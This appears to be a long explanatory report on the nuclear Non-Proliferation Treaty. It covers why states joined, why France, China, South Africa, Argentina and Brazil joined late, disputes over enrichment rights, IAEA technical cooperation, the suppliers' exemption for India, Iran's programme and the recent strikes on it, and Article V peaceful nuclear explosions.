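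West Germany faced the threat that American soldiers might leave. Gerzhoy's *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015) examines the country's interest in nuclear weapons between 1954 and 1969. It concludes that a guarantee may not be enough, and that the protector may also have to threaten to abandon its ally. Alexander Lanoszka, who studied West Germany, Japan and South Korea for the book *Atomic Assurance*, thinks that American coercion mattered less than scholars assume. He argues that an ally's economic or technological dependence works better than military threats once a nuclear programme is under way, according to a summary by the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), *Paul van Hooft contributes to H-Diplo roundtable on Alexander Lanoszka's Atomic Assurance*. Both accounts agree that a promise of protection was not enough on its own.

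In Coe and Vaynman's theory of superpower collusion, states joined the treaty willingly, apart from a few that were coerced. To test the theory, they collected data on how the superpowers reacted when a state failed to join or broke the treaty's terms. The theory predicts that both superpowers would put pressure on such states and that neither would reward or protect them. The data support these predictions, but they are better evidence of what the superpowers did than of whether their actions changed any state's decision. Some exceptions also don't fit the theory. Until India's nuclear test, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger was secretly telling Japan that the United States did not want it to ratify the treaty, because he wanted China to remain unsure of Japan's nuclear intentions.

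Economic sanctions are harder to assess, because the governments that fear them most may never do anything to provoke them. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) argues that this has hidden their effect. Nearly a dozen countries began nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since, according to Brown University's *Nicholas Miller*. In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that made American sanctions a credible threat. Miller found that countries dependent on the United States then became less likely to seek the bomb. The countries that still sought it were mostly isolated regimes with little to lose, so the sanctions the United States did impose usually failed.

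Miller's dissertation, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), adds case studies of Taiwan and Pakistan. He concludes that a threat can stop a programme already under way if the country depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions. Taiwan, which relied on the United States for its security, fits this well. American officials blocked its efforts to obtain plutonium technology in the mid-1970s.

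One objection is that the United States enforced its policy unevenly. President Carter exempted India from sanctions, and the Reagan administration continued full military aid to Pakistan because it wanted help against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. A dependent country could reasonably hope to become an exception too. The dates also limit what Miller's theory can explain. Sanctions laws from the late 1970s may have stopped members from starting weapons programmes, but they cannot explain why Sweden, West Germany and South Korea joined, because all three had joined before the laws were passed.

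### Does membership restrain anyone?

Whether countries joined willingly also affects how much credit the treaty deserves. Suppose that 90 countries with no interest in nuclear weapons join, while 10 that are interested stay out. If 5 of those 10 start a weapons programme, the share of countries with programmes is 50 percent among outsiders and zero among members, even if the treaty has not changed any country's behaviour. This selection problem affects every simple comparison of members with non-members.

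Countries' actual reasons for joining are harder to determine, because governments do not reveal them. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), points out that a government that wanted the bomb and signed under pressure will claim it never wanted one. Another government may want a bomb after its predecessor has joined, and find that it cannot expel the inspectors without alerting everyone. The treaty would restrain both governments, but in the data their countries would look the same as one that never wanted a bomb, such as Saint Lucia.

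Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They used each country's other characteristics to estimate how likely it was to ratify in a given year, then paired members with non-members that had been similarly likely to join. The estimated annual probability of pursuing nuclear weapons was 1.14 percent for members and 6.65 percent for non-members.

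Pairing governments is only as reliable as the characteristics used to match them. If two governments look alike on paper but one secretly wants a bomb, a difference that existed beforehand will look like an effect of the treaty. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that such hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse their result. Their study is therefore the best statistical evidence that the treaty restrains its members, but the wider literature is less consistent. Of the 13 quantitative studies they reviewed, 6 linked membership with less proliferation, and 7 found mixed results or no significant relationship. Part of the reason is that so few countries have sought the bomb that reclassifying one or two can change a result.

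Membership might matter even to a country that joined reluctantly. Bressler (2021), in *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, notes that no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while it was under the treaty and its safeguards. Inspections make cheating riskier and give each member some evidence that its neighbours are keeping their word. Kaplow (2014) built a theory on the second point. If states will hold back only when others do, the treaty's past record should affect whether they comply in future. He tested this on violations of the non-proliferation rules and found strong support. If the theory is right, an undetected or unpunished bomb programme does harm beyond the bomb itself, because it gives other members a reason to reconsider their own compliance.

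The peaceful technology that members receive could undermine the treaty's aim of limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Kaplow found that countries receiving IAEA technical aid related to the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue weapons. This does not prove that the aid caused the weapons programmes, since a government considering a bomb has good reason to ask for such help. Either way, some of the aid meant to reward restraint went to countries that were not showing it.

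### How much the promised benefits mattered

The promised benefits seem to have played only a modest part in persuading countries to join. Most members gave up little by joining, and the benefits were a bonus. They were not enough for several of the countries most capable of building a bomb, which wanted protection, faced threats, or both. Comparisons between countries, like Verdier's, cannot measure how many non-nuclear states would have stayed out without the promise of peaceful benefits, because the treaty made the same promise to all of them.

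Italy, Japan and South Korea are more informative cases. All three cared a great deal about nuclear technology, but Article IV's promise of it had not been enough to make them ratify. One reason is that countries outside the treaty could still import nuclear material if they accepted safeguards on the particular plants that used it. Access became an effective incentive only when suppliers threatened to cut off what these countries already had.

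There is less evidence that countries joined because of the disarmament promise. Verdier leaves it out of his model, and argues that serious disarmament would have made the superpowers' guarantees less believable. Countries that relied on American nuclear weapons therefore had mixed feelings about abolishing them. Yet Japan, which was one of these countries, pressed for a disarmament commitment in 1967. The promise may have made the treaty easier to defend as fair, even for governments that had other reasons to sign.

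The private arrangements also need renewing. In April 2023 the United States agreed to consult South Korea more closely on nuclear matters and to send strategic forces to the area more visibly, and South Korea reaffirmed that it would not build a bomb. According to Anderson and colleagues, the United States had to offer more for the same restraint now that North Korean missiles can reach American territory. The United States also has less leverage over nuclear supplies. Of 33 foreign-built power reactors begun between 2000 and the early 2020s, American companies supplied 4, and Chinese and Russian companies supplied 19.

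## Why did France, China, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil join late?

France, China, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil stayed out of the treaty for more than twenty years and then joined between 1991 and 1998. France and China already had nuclear weapons when it opened for signature. South Africa secretly built some before it joined. Argentina and Brazil learned to enrich uranium but never made a bomb. Unlike most members, all five either had nuclear weapons or could have built them, so it matters whether the treaty changed their plans or they joined only after their plans had changed.

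### France and China

France abstained when the General Assembly voted on the treaty in June 1968. Its delegate, Armand Bérard, said that the real issue was effective nuclear disarmament, but he promised that France would behave exactly like the countries that joined. *The treaty on the non-proliferation of nuclear weapons* (1968), a French foreign ministry note from that July in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, records that no delegation criticised this position. French officials also argued that the treaty would entrench the monopoly of the five nuclear powers, according to the archival summary *Pages 111-112 from rg 0380 ud-wx-1343-q container 3* (2023). France was one of the five and would itself benefit from that monopoly.

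The People's Republic of China had no vote in 1968 because the government on Taiwan held China's seat at the United Nations until 1971. The Taiwan government also signed the treaty in China's name. Beijing still had some influence on the debate. The French note describes Albania, one of the four countries that voted against the treaty, as entirely won over to the Chinese position. It adds that two of the others, Tanzania and Zambia, had just signed an economic agreement with China. In the 1970s China criticised the treaty as a conspiracy by the superpowers to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons, according to *27 years on, China is still committed to the NPT treaty*, an article by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN.

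France and China had both tested a bomb before the 1967 cut-off date, in 1960 and 1964 respectively. They therefore had what Verdier calls an open invitation to join as nuclear powers. They could join without giving up any warheads or having to accept inspections. Their main new duties were not to help other countries get the bomb and to export nuclear material only under safeguards. France had promised the first in 1968, and it had coordinated its export rules with other suppliers since the 1970s. China had more to change, and the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Pact Gets OK of Lawmakers* (1991) reported particular Western concern about Chinese nuclear assistance to the Third World.

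President François Mitterrand announced in June 1991 that France would join the treaty, which left China as the only declared nuclear power that rejected it. In August the Chinese premier, Li Peng, said that China agreed in principle to join. Zhan (2022), in *China and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (1968-1992)*, links China's change of position to its rising international status after the Cold War, when arms control became a way of dealing with other major powers. *China's Interface with the Non-Proliferation Treaty*, from the Indian think tank Takshashila, puts more weight on economic reform and the need to repair China's image after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. The timing favours an explanation based on reputation, because Chinese views of the treaty had softened during the 1980s, but the government did not act until it was isolated on the issue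 and had little goodwill in the West.

China joined on 9 March 1992 and France on 3 August 1992. China's instrument of accession contained a long statement, which the US government's list of parties to the treaty gives in translation. The statement called for all nuclear-weapon states to promise never to use nuclear weapons first and to bring home those they had stationed abroad. It also declared Taiwan's signature null and void. These demands did not bind any other state, and China could go on criticising the treaty's inequality while being one of the states that benefited from it. Sha Zukang, a Chinese ambassador interviewed for the Wilson Center Digital Archive (2016), recalled that many people thought the treaty discriminatory and that China had reservations before and after it joined.

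### South Africa

South Africa did not sign the treaty, although it had neither opposed it nor abstained in the 1968 vote. It mined large amounts of uranium, and by 1967 its scientists had secretly tested a way to enrich it. Membership would have opened that work to inspectors. According to *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly, 2025), which draws on South African, American and IAEA archives, the government approved research on peaceful nuclear explosives for mining in 1971, and Prime Minister John Vorster turned the project into a weapons programme in 1974.

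F. W. de Klerk, the last president of the apartheid era, gave South Africa's official reasons for building nuclear weapons in his *Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session* (1993). He said that the country feared Soviet expansion in the region, that Cuban forces had been building up in Angola from 1975, and that no outside power would help if South Africa were attacked. The government planned seven bombs and completed six. NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types* estimates that each contained 50 to 60 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and had a yield of 10 to 18 kilotons, close to that of the Hiroshima bomb. De Klerk said that South Africa never intended to use the bombs. If its position became desperate, it would privately reveal them to a power such as the United States in the hope of persuading that power to intervene.

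South Africa stayed out of the treaty despite fourteen years of outside pressure. In 1975 the United States stopped supplying fuel for a South African research reactor and refused to refund the money already paid. In 1977 Soviet satellites detected nuclear test shafts in the Kalahari Desert, and several governments threatened sanctions. South Africa promised not to test a bomb but kept building them. In 1986 the US Congress passed a sanctions law that included its demands on both apartheid and the treaty.

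Pauly argues that combining the demands over apartheid and the bomb was a mistake if the aim was to get South Africa to sign. The country's leaders believed the threats and felt the damage to their economy, but they expected sanctions to continue because of apartheid whatever they did about the bomb. Andre Buys, who worked on South Africa's nuclear strategy, later described the reasoning: "If I have to take the punishment, I at least want to be guilty." But dropping the demand over apartheid would have meant tolerating it in exchange for a signature.

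De Klerk took office in September 1989, when the reasons for the programme were disappearing. Angola had a ceasefire, Cuba had agreed to withdraw 50,000 troops from there, and the Cold War was ending. He told a small group of ministers and officials that he would make South Africa fully democratic and dismantle its bombs to end the country's isolation. Pauly adds a motive missing from De Klerk's speech, which is that white leaders who expected to lose power did not want a government led by the African National Congress to inherit nuclear weapons.

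De Klerk ordered the destruction of the bombs in February 1990, and technicians had nearly finished the work when South Africa joined the treaty as a non-nuclear state on 10 July 1991. President George H. W. Bush lifted the sanctions in the 1986 law on the same day. By then South Africa had also met the law's conditions on political reform, so the timing does not show that he lifted them because it joined the treaty. Verdier credits American diplomacy with an important role in South Africa's disarmament. The damage from isolation clearly mattered to De Klerk, but the United States had been applying pressure since 1975, and he decided to disarm only after the war in Angola and the politics of apartheid had changed.

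South Africa could also hide that the bombs had existed by dismantling them before it joined. Officials feared that admitting to the bombs would bring forceful inspections like those in Iraq after the Gulf War. They declared several hundred kilograms of weapons-grade uranium to the IAEA but did not say what it had been for. Waldo Stumpf, a former head of the country's Atomic Energy Corporation, recalled that the inspectors "never asked us, so we never had to lie." The treaty does not require a new member to explain its past, and the inspectors concentrated on whether any material was missing.

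De Klerk disclosed the programme on 24 March 1993. He complained that allegations of hidden uranium were harming South Africa's nuclear exports. The CIA's *South Africa* (1993), an intelligence brief written the next day, concluded that he wanted to end foreign and domestic scrutiny. The South African newspaper Mail & Guardian suggests that he had delayed to avoid antagonising white conservatives, whose support he needed for wider reforms until a whites-only referendum in March 1992. IAEA inspections between April and August 1993 confirmed that the weapons were gone, and South Africa is still the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. Accounting for all the uranium took until 2010, because inspectors had to open and measure every drum of waste.

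### Argentina and Brazil

In 1968 Argentina and Brazil objected above all to the Non-Proliferation Treaty's ban on peaceful nuclear explosions. The year before, they had signed the Treaty of Tlatelolco, whose Article 18 allows members to set off such explosions under international inspection, with their own devices or with outside help. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Compilation of Comments on the Treaty of Tlatelolco* (1968) includes their statements to the United Nations in May 1968. Brazil's foreign minister, José de Magalhães Pinto, wanted the new treaty to recognise the rights in Article 18. Argentina's delegate, José María Ruda, said that the draft cut non-nuclear states off from a whole line of research. Canada's delegate replied that any nuclear explosive had to count as a weapon, and cited Mexico's opinion that the two treaties did not conflict. Argentina and Brazil both abstained.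 Mexico's ambassador reported that they saw value in the new treaty but would not support it while it contained the ban (*Report of the Representative of Mexico, Ambassador Alfonso García Robles*, 1968).

Brazil's delegate also complained, in the United Nations General Assembly's *First Committee, 1611th Meeting* (1968), that the Geneva negotiators had worked quickly only when their purpose was "disarming nations which were already disarmed". He considered the treaty's initial term of 25 years an admission that the superpowers did not expect to disarm before 1993. He said Brazil would give up nuclear weapons but not "the benefits of science, progress and technology".

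Under military rule, Argentina and Brazil both worked on uranium enrichment outside full safeguards, and each worried about what the other might be building. Argentina announced that it had mastered enrichment in November 1983, and Brazil did so in 1987. For years the Treaty of Tlatelolco did not bind them either, because Argentina had not ratified it and Brazil had ratified it on the condition that every eligible country take part.

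Relations between Argentina and Brazil had started to improve before military rule ended. The two countries settled a dispute over dams on the Paraná River in 1979 and agreed to cooperate on nuclear energy in 1980. Civilian rule returned to Argentina in 1983 and to Brazil in 1985, bringing to power leaders who wanted control over their militaries' nuclear projects and saw little benefit in the rivalry. The new presidents, Raúl Alfonsín and José Sarney, invited each other to visit enrichment plants that had been secret. Brazil's 1988 constitution restricted nuclear activity to peaceful purposes.

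In July 1991 Argentina and Brazil signed an agreement to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes. It set up the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Each country reports its nuclear material to the agency, which sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian plants and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones. The agreement also ruled out peaceful nuclear explosions, so both governments gave up their main 1968 objection to the NPT years before they joined it. In December 1991 they signed a further agreement with ABACC and the IAEA, which placed all their nuclear material under international safeguards from 1994.

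This arrangement gave Argentina and Brazil evidence that the other was not building a bomb, and it gave neither country a privileged status. Because they mainly feared each other, that evidence was the most useful thing the NPT could have offered them. In the terms of Verdier's model, the advantage that a bomb would give either country over its rival had shrunk by 1991, so each would give up less by joining the treaty.

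Argentina and Brazil were opening their economies and wanted advanced imports, which gave them another reason to accept inspections. A 1978 American law barred nuclear assistance to countries that did not accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, and in 1992 the other main suppliers adopted a similar condition for major sales. The two countries' agreement with the IAEA met most of the suppliers' requirements, so joining the NPT gained them fairly little beyond acceptance by other countries.

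Argentina joined on 10 February 1995, two months before the conference that made the treaty permanent. President Carlos Menem was seeking closer relations with the United States. Argentina attached a declaration that the treaty must not hinder peaceful nuclear cooperation with other Latin American states, which protected its dealings with Brazil, which had not yet joined. Brazil joined on 18 September 1998. Its Congress approved accession on the understanding that the nuclear powers would take effective measures to disarm, so the complaint of 1968 continued after Brazil joined.

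### Which causes mattered most

| Country | Joined | Class | Nuclear weapons on joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 10 July 1991 | Non-nuclear | None, after dismantling six |
| China | 9 March 1992 | Nuclear-weapon | Kept its arsenal |
| France | 3 August 1992 | Nuclear-weapon | Kept its arsenal |
| Argentina | 10 February 1995 | Non-nuclear | Never had any |
| Brazil | 18 September 1998 | Non-nuclear | Never had any |

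South Africa, Argentina and Brazil joined mainly because the threat or rivalry behind their nuclear programmes faded, and new leaders then had their own reasons to end them. Outside pressure and the prospect of trade made membership more attractive, but both had existed through most of the 1970s and 1980s without persuading any of the three to sign. This explanation doesn't apply to France and China, which kept their weapons and gained respectability while giving up little.

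The treaty's growing membership probably affected when these countries joined more than whether they did. It rose from 97 parties at the end of 1975 to 141 at the end of 1990, according to VCDNP's *NPT Briefing Book 2019 Section Three* (2020). Verdier's data show no general tendency to conform, but a holdout with a nuclear industry became more conspicuous as the number of outsiders fell. South Africa's neighbours are a special case, because its government said in 1990 that it would join if the rest of the region did. Zambia and Tanzania, which had both voted against the treaty in 1968, joined within weeks of each other in the spring of 1991, shortly before South Africa.

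The treaty's terms of entry depend on whether a country had tested a bomb before 1967. China joined with hundreds of warheads and received a recognised right to stay armed for the time being, while South Africa had to destroy its six bombs before it could join. A country that armed itself after the cut-off can therefore join only once it no longer wants its weapons, and the treaty does little to bring that about. India, Israel and Pakistan face the same terms as South Africa did, but the conflicts that led them to arm, unlike South Africa's, have not ended.

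## Have the promised peaceful benefits been delivered?

Treaty members have received much of the peaceful nuclear technology they wanted, especially for medicine and farming, and more than twenty states without nuclear weapons run nuclear power plants. Suppliers have been much less willing to share the plants that make reactor fuel, because the same plants can make material for a bomb. No country ever received one of the peaceful nuclear explosions that Article V promised.

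### Does the "inalienable right" include enrichment?

Article IV of the treaty protects the "research, production and use" of nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, but it does not mention enriching uranium or reprocessing used fuel for plutonium. Argentina and Brazil kept their enrichment plants when they joined the treaty, while Iran has faced sanctions and air strikes over its plants.

A country that enriches uranium for power stations has already done most of the enrichment needed for bomb material. In natural uranium, about 7 atoms in every 1,000 are uranium-235. A plant has to remove about 860 of the other 993 atoms to reach the 5 percent that most reactors use, but only about 132 more to reach 90 percent, the usual level for weapons. Real plants also lose some uranium-235 as waste, but most of the effort still goes into reaching 5 percent.

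Supporters of a broad right to peaceful nuclear technology argue that anything the treaty does not prohibit remains lawful, and no article prohibits enrichment. Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Inducements*, wants the United States to offer its allies incentives to forgo enrichment and reprocessing, but he accepts that the treaty allows both if inspectors can monitor them. Germany, Japan and the Netherlands have enriched uranium for decades as non-nuclear-weapon states, and Japan has also separated plutonium.

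The United States has held that the treaty is "silent" on whether its members may develop the full fuel cycle. Ford (2005), a State Department official, presented this position to that year's review conference in *NPT Article IV*. He added that a country that breaks the ban on weapons cannot use Article IV to avoid the consequences. He named Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea as countries that had sought enrichment or reprocessing for weapons.

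The treaty's silence supports Ford's opponents more than it supports him, because a state does not need permission to do something a treaty does not regulate. His point about violators is stronger, but the treaty does not specify who decides that a country has broken Article II, or how that country gets its rights back.

Ford's argument about sales is stronger. He told the conference that Article IV does not oblige any country to supply a particular technology or buyer, and that the words "fullest possible" allow for limits. The paragraph in Article III that buyers can cite restrains inspectors, since it says safeguards must avoid hampering members' economic or technological development, but it doesn't require anyone to sell. A member may therefore build an enrichment plant even if every supplier exercises its right to refuse help.

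American presidents have tried to turn such refusals into a general rule. In 2004 George W. Bush proposed that suppliers sell enrichment and reprocessing equipment only to countries that already had full-scale plants, and guarantee reasonably priced reactor fuel to countries that renounced both technologies. The other suppliers did not agree. The Obama administration then asked individual countries to give up both technologies in return for American nuclear cooperation. According to Volpe, the United Arab Emirates and Taiwan accepted, but Vietnam, Jordan, South Korea and Saudi Arabia were hard to persuade. In November 2025, however, the United States said it would support a process leading to civilian enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea.

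In 2017, the IAEA opened a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan to reduce countries' need to enrich their own uranium. Countries can buy from it if their normal supply fails for political reasons, and they do not have to renounce enrichment first. The reserve holds about 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, roughly enough to fill one large reactor. It would help a country with a single plant through an interruption, but it could not replace a supplier for a large nuclear industry.

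### Reactors, hospitals and farms

Power reactors are the most valuable benefit members have obtained, though they have had to pay for them. By Ford's count, the United States had agreements in 2005 that allowed it to export reactors and fuel to 45 parties. The United Arab Emirates had no nuclear industry then and now runs four South Korean reactors. Russia has sold reactors to Bangladesh, Egypt and Turkey. But only about one in eight states without nuclear weapons has a nuclear power plant, and for most of the others, cost is a bigger obstacle than suppliers refusing to sell.

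Most members receive smaller benefits through the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, which provides training, equipment and expert advice. The IAEA told its board that the programme supported 151 countries and territories in 2024, 36 of them among the least developed. In 2025 the largest areas of spending were health and nutrition, food and agriculture, and safety and security, according to the EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 3* (2026).

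Much of the medical work concerns cancer, since many poor countries have no radiotherapy. The agency's Rays of Hope programme, which began in Africa in 2022, now has 18 regional centres that train staff and support hospitals in neighbouring countries. In agriculture, the agency helps governments control insect pests by releasing males sterilised with radiation, so that the wild females they mate with produce no young. Its scientists also use isotopes to trace where groundwater comes from and how fast it refills. These medical, farming and water projects do not bring a country noticeably closer to building a bomb.

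The programme's funding is modest. The IAEA's *The Agency’s Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) gives these figures for 2026:

| Purpose | Million euros | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections and other verification | 171.4 | Compulsory contributions |
| Nuclear power, fuel cycle and science | 47.7 | Compulsory contributions |
| Nuclear techniques for development | 48.5 | Compulsory contributions |
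| Managing technical cooperation | 31.1 | Compulsory contributions |
| Technical cooperation projects | 129.1 | Mostly voluntary contributions |

If the projects reach as many countries as in 2024, each country will receive about €850,000 on average, while a large power reactor costs several billion euros. Safeguards take 39 percent of the agency's regular budget, although Iran's Permanent Mission in Vienna (2026) complained that they take most of it. The three promotional programmes in the table take another 29 percent, and with the projects added, promotion receives more than safeguards. But Iran's complaint has some merit, because about half of the promotional total lies outside the regular budget, which members must fund.

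Governments can choose whether to pay into the IAEA's Technical Cooperation Fund, which finances the projects. Of the agency's 177 member countries in 2024, 111 paid their full share, 16 paid part and 50 paid nothing, according to IAEA figures. The large donors mostly pay. The IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Fund Allocation for 2025* (2024) set a target of €98 million for 2025, and the fund received 99.6 percent of it.

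The recipients are grateful for particular projects but dissatisfied with the overall level of support. In two statements to the IAEA board that June, the G-77 and China (2026), a group of developing countries, praised the cancer and farming work but said that funding was still not "sufficient, assured and predictable". New resources for the programme had fallen in 2025 while demand grew. The group also objected to delays and denials of equipment, and to visa refusals that kept experts and trainees from travelling. European governments consider their support for the programme generous. The EU and its members gave over €26 million in 2025. Both descriptions are accurate because Article IV does not specify how much support is enough.

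The G-77 and China also insist that the aid should come without conditions, and it largely does. A country has to belong to the IAEA to receive it, but not to the NPT. India, whose ambassador delivered one of the group's two statements, has never joined the treaty. Technical cooperation is therefore a poor reward for giving up nuclear weapons. There is also statistical evidence that some of it went to countries that later pursued them.

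### Suppliers' rules and the exemption for India

The exporters in the Nuclear Suppliers Group first met in London in 1975 and published guidelines for nuclear trade in 1978. The guidelines list items, such as reactors, fuel and enrichment equipment, that members should export only under safeguards and with the recipient's promise of peaceful use. The group now has 48 members and decides by consensus. Its guidelines are not a treaty, so each government applies them through its own export laws.

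At first, a country outside the NPT could keep an imported reactor under inspection and run a separate weapons programme with its own materials. In April 1992, 22 years after the treaty entered into force, the Nuclear Suppliers Group closed this gap by requiring full-scope safeguards, which cover all of a non-nuclear buyer's nuclear material, for major sales. The new condition added no obligations for the treaty's non-nuclear members, which already owed such safeguards, and gave them an advantage over countries that had stayed out.

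Other restrictions do apply to the treaty's members. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group began to control dual-use goods, such as precision machine tools, which have both ordinary industrial and nuclear uses. In 2011 it tightened its conditions for selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. Developing countries object that a group in which most of them have no seat decides what they may buy. Suppliers reply that Article I forbids the nuclear-weapon states to help anyone acquire the bomb, and that careless exports would provide such help. Iraq's purchases before the 1991 Gulf War support the suppliers' argument, because Iraq was a party to the treaty and had used imported industrial equipment in a secret weapons programme.

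The suppliers weakened their own argument on 6 September 2008, when the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its full-scope safeguards condition. President Bush and India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, had agreed in 2005 to resume civilian nuclear trade, but American law and the group's guidelines both barred this because India had nuclear weapons and did not accept full-scope safeguards. Congress changed the law in 2006, and the group agreed to the exemption after Austria, Ireland and New Zealand had held out for tighter terms.

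India promised to separate its civilian plants from its military ones and to place 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards, which left eight outside inspection. It also promised to sign an Additional Protocol and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. It did not have to join the NPT, sign the test ban treaty or stop making material for weapons.

Supporters of the exemption, including Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, argued that India was never going to disarm, so it was better to inspect more of its reactors and tie it to the suppliers' export rules. Critics answered that India had little uranium of its own, and that imported fuel for its power stations would free domestic uranium for bombs. They also considered the exemption unfair to countries such as South Africa and Brazil, which had accepted inspections of all their nuclear facilities to trade freely.

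India opened more reactors to inspection, but it chose which ones and could keep its weapons programme closed to inspectors. The damage to the bargain is harder to measure, and no member left the treaty in protest. But since 1992 access to nuclear trade had been one of the few benefits reserved for countries that accepted inspections of all their nuclear activities, and the suppliers gave it to a country that had built nuclear weapons. Pakistan asked for the same treatment and did not get it, which suggests that India's size and its value as a partner to the United States mattered more than any general rule.

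### Iran's enrichment programme and the attacks on it

Iran joined the treaty in 1970 and says that Article IV entitles it to enrich uranium. It built its first large enrichment plant, at Natanz, in secret, and an Iranian opposition group revealed the site in 2002. Iran replied that it did not yet have to declare the plant because it contained no nuclear material. Inspectors then found that Iran had also hidden years of uranium experiments that it was required to declare. The IAEA board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement in 2005, and from 2006 the Security Council ordered it to suspend enrichment.

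Iran bases its case for making its own fuel partly on past failures by foreign suppliers. After the 1979 revolution, the United States stopped supplying Iran's research reactor, a German company abandoned the half-built power station at Bushehr, and Iran never received uranium from a French enrichment plant in which it had invested. But Russia finished Bushehr and supplies it with uranium enriched to 4.5 percent. Iran has had no comparable civilian need for uranium enriched to 60 percent, which it began producing in 2021.

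A 2015 compromise between Iran and six powers allowed Iran to enrich uranium, but only to 3.67 percent and with a small stockpile, under close inspection. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran stopped observing the limits over the following years.

In June 2025, a day after the IAEA board again found Iran in breach of its obligations, Israel began a 12-day war with Iran. During that war, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that were under safeguards. More strikes followed in the war that began on 28 February 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Inspectors have been unable to return to the sites bombed in 2025. In June 2026 the IAEA (2026) told its board that it had lost track of the material there, including 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. If Iran enriched that uranium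 further, it would be enough for about ten bombs by the agency's usual measure.

Two days later, in *Iran Statement at the IAEA Board of Governer*, Iran's ambassador to the agency, Najafi (2026), told the board that the agency had never reported the diversion of even one gram of nuclear material in Iran. He called peaceful use an inherent right and accused the agency of failing to express even concern about unprecedented attacks on safeguarded plants. But the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, had told the same meeting that an attack on any nuclear facility was "taboo", although he didn't blame anyone by name. Whether the agency has reported diversion is also too narrow a test, because nobody can currently confirm where the 440 kilograms are.

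States had already argued over the attacks at the May 2026 review conference. An early draft of its final document noted "grave concerns" about them and called for maximum restraint. The United States objected because it felt implicated, while Iran objected to a passage that named it as a proliferation concern, according to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026). Iran wanted the document to condemn attacks on safeguarded plants as violations of the United Nations Charter, as Sethi (2026) describes in *Iran At NPT RevCon 2026*. The last draft dropped the passage on the attacks but kept a sentence about Iran. Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, that Iran would not accept this, and the dispute was one reason the conference ended without a final document.

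Governments had once agreed on much stronger language. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid and affirmed Iraq's right to peaceful nuclear development. Osirak was also under safeguards, so the attacks on Iran were not as unprecedented as Najafi claimed. In 1991 it emerged that Iraq had been trying to build a bomb at other sites. The case supported arguments on both sides, because it showed that inspectors could miss a weapons programme and that bombing the reactor had not ended Iraq's interest in one.

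Iran and its opponents also disagree about what has to happen next. At the November 2026 board meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" inspectors (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Iran had told the agency in a letter that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president threatened further attacks (Liechtenstein 2026, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*). It also worried that information about its programme might leak. In June, Russia had supported Iran by calling the agency's report on it legally invalid, a position that China shared (Ulyanov 2026, *Statement by Permanent Representative of the Russian Federation*).

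A country that expects more air strikes has an obvious reason not to reveal where its uranium is. But the treaty does not let a member suspend inspections because of an attack, and Iran suspended them under its own law in July 2025. Its foreign ministry still said in November that Iran would keep to its NPT obligations as long as it remained a party, according to Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026). The attacks have also made it harder to establish the facts. Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan in June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing began. They had to cancel and have never seen the plant.

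### Article V and the peaceful explosions

In the 1960s many engineers expected nuclear explosives to become an ordinary tool for moving earth. Brazilian officials spoke of using them to dig canals between river basins and reach oil and minerals. India hoped to use them in mining, and its negotiator, V. C. Trivedi, warned against "atomic apartheid" in peaceful development. India also had a military interest. Its prime minister approved work on a peaceful explosive soon after China's first bomb test in 1964, and that work would give India most of what it needed for a weapon.

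The prices that the US Atomic Energy Commission projected in 1964 looked attractive, at $350,000 for a 10-kiloton explosive and $600,000 for a 2-megaton one, which is 200 times as powerful. Moving each extra tonne of rock in a large project would therefore cost very little. The charges excluded safety studies, transport and drilling the hole. Article V ruled out any charge for research and development, so the nuclear powers would have borne that cost.

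The United States had been testing peaceful uses of nuclear explosions since 1961 under a programme called Plowshare. Its best-known test, Sedan, was a 104-kiloton explosion under the Nevada desert in July 1962. It left a crater nearly 100 metres deep and 390 metres wide, and spread radioactive dust across several states. By then, opposition from local people and biologists had helped to stop a plan to blast a harbour in Alaska. In 1970, a commission studying a new canal through Central America advised against relying on nuclear excavation, because nobody had shown that it was feasible or that other countries would accept it.

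Plowshare's later tests were meant to free natural gas from tight rock. Three experiments in New Mexico and Colorado between 1967 and 1973 did release gas, but it was slightly radioactive and no company sold it. Even 25 years of production could have repaid at most 40 percent of the $82 million spent. In 1974 Colorado's voters gave themselves a veto over any further nuclear explosions in the state. The United States carried out 27 Plowshare tests and closed the programme in 1977.

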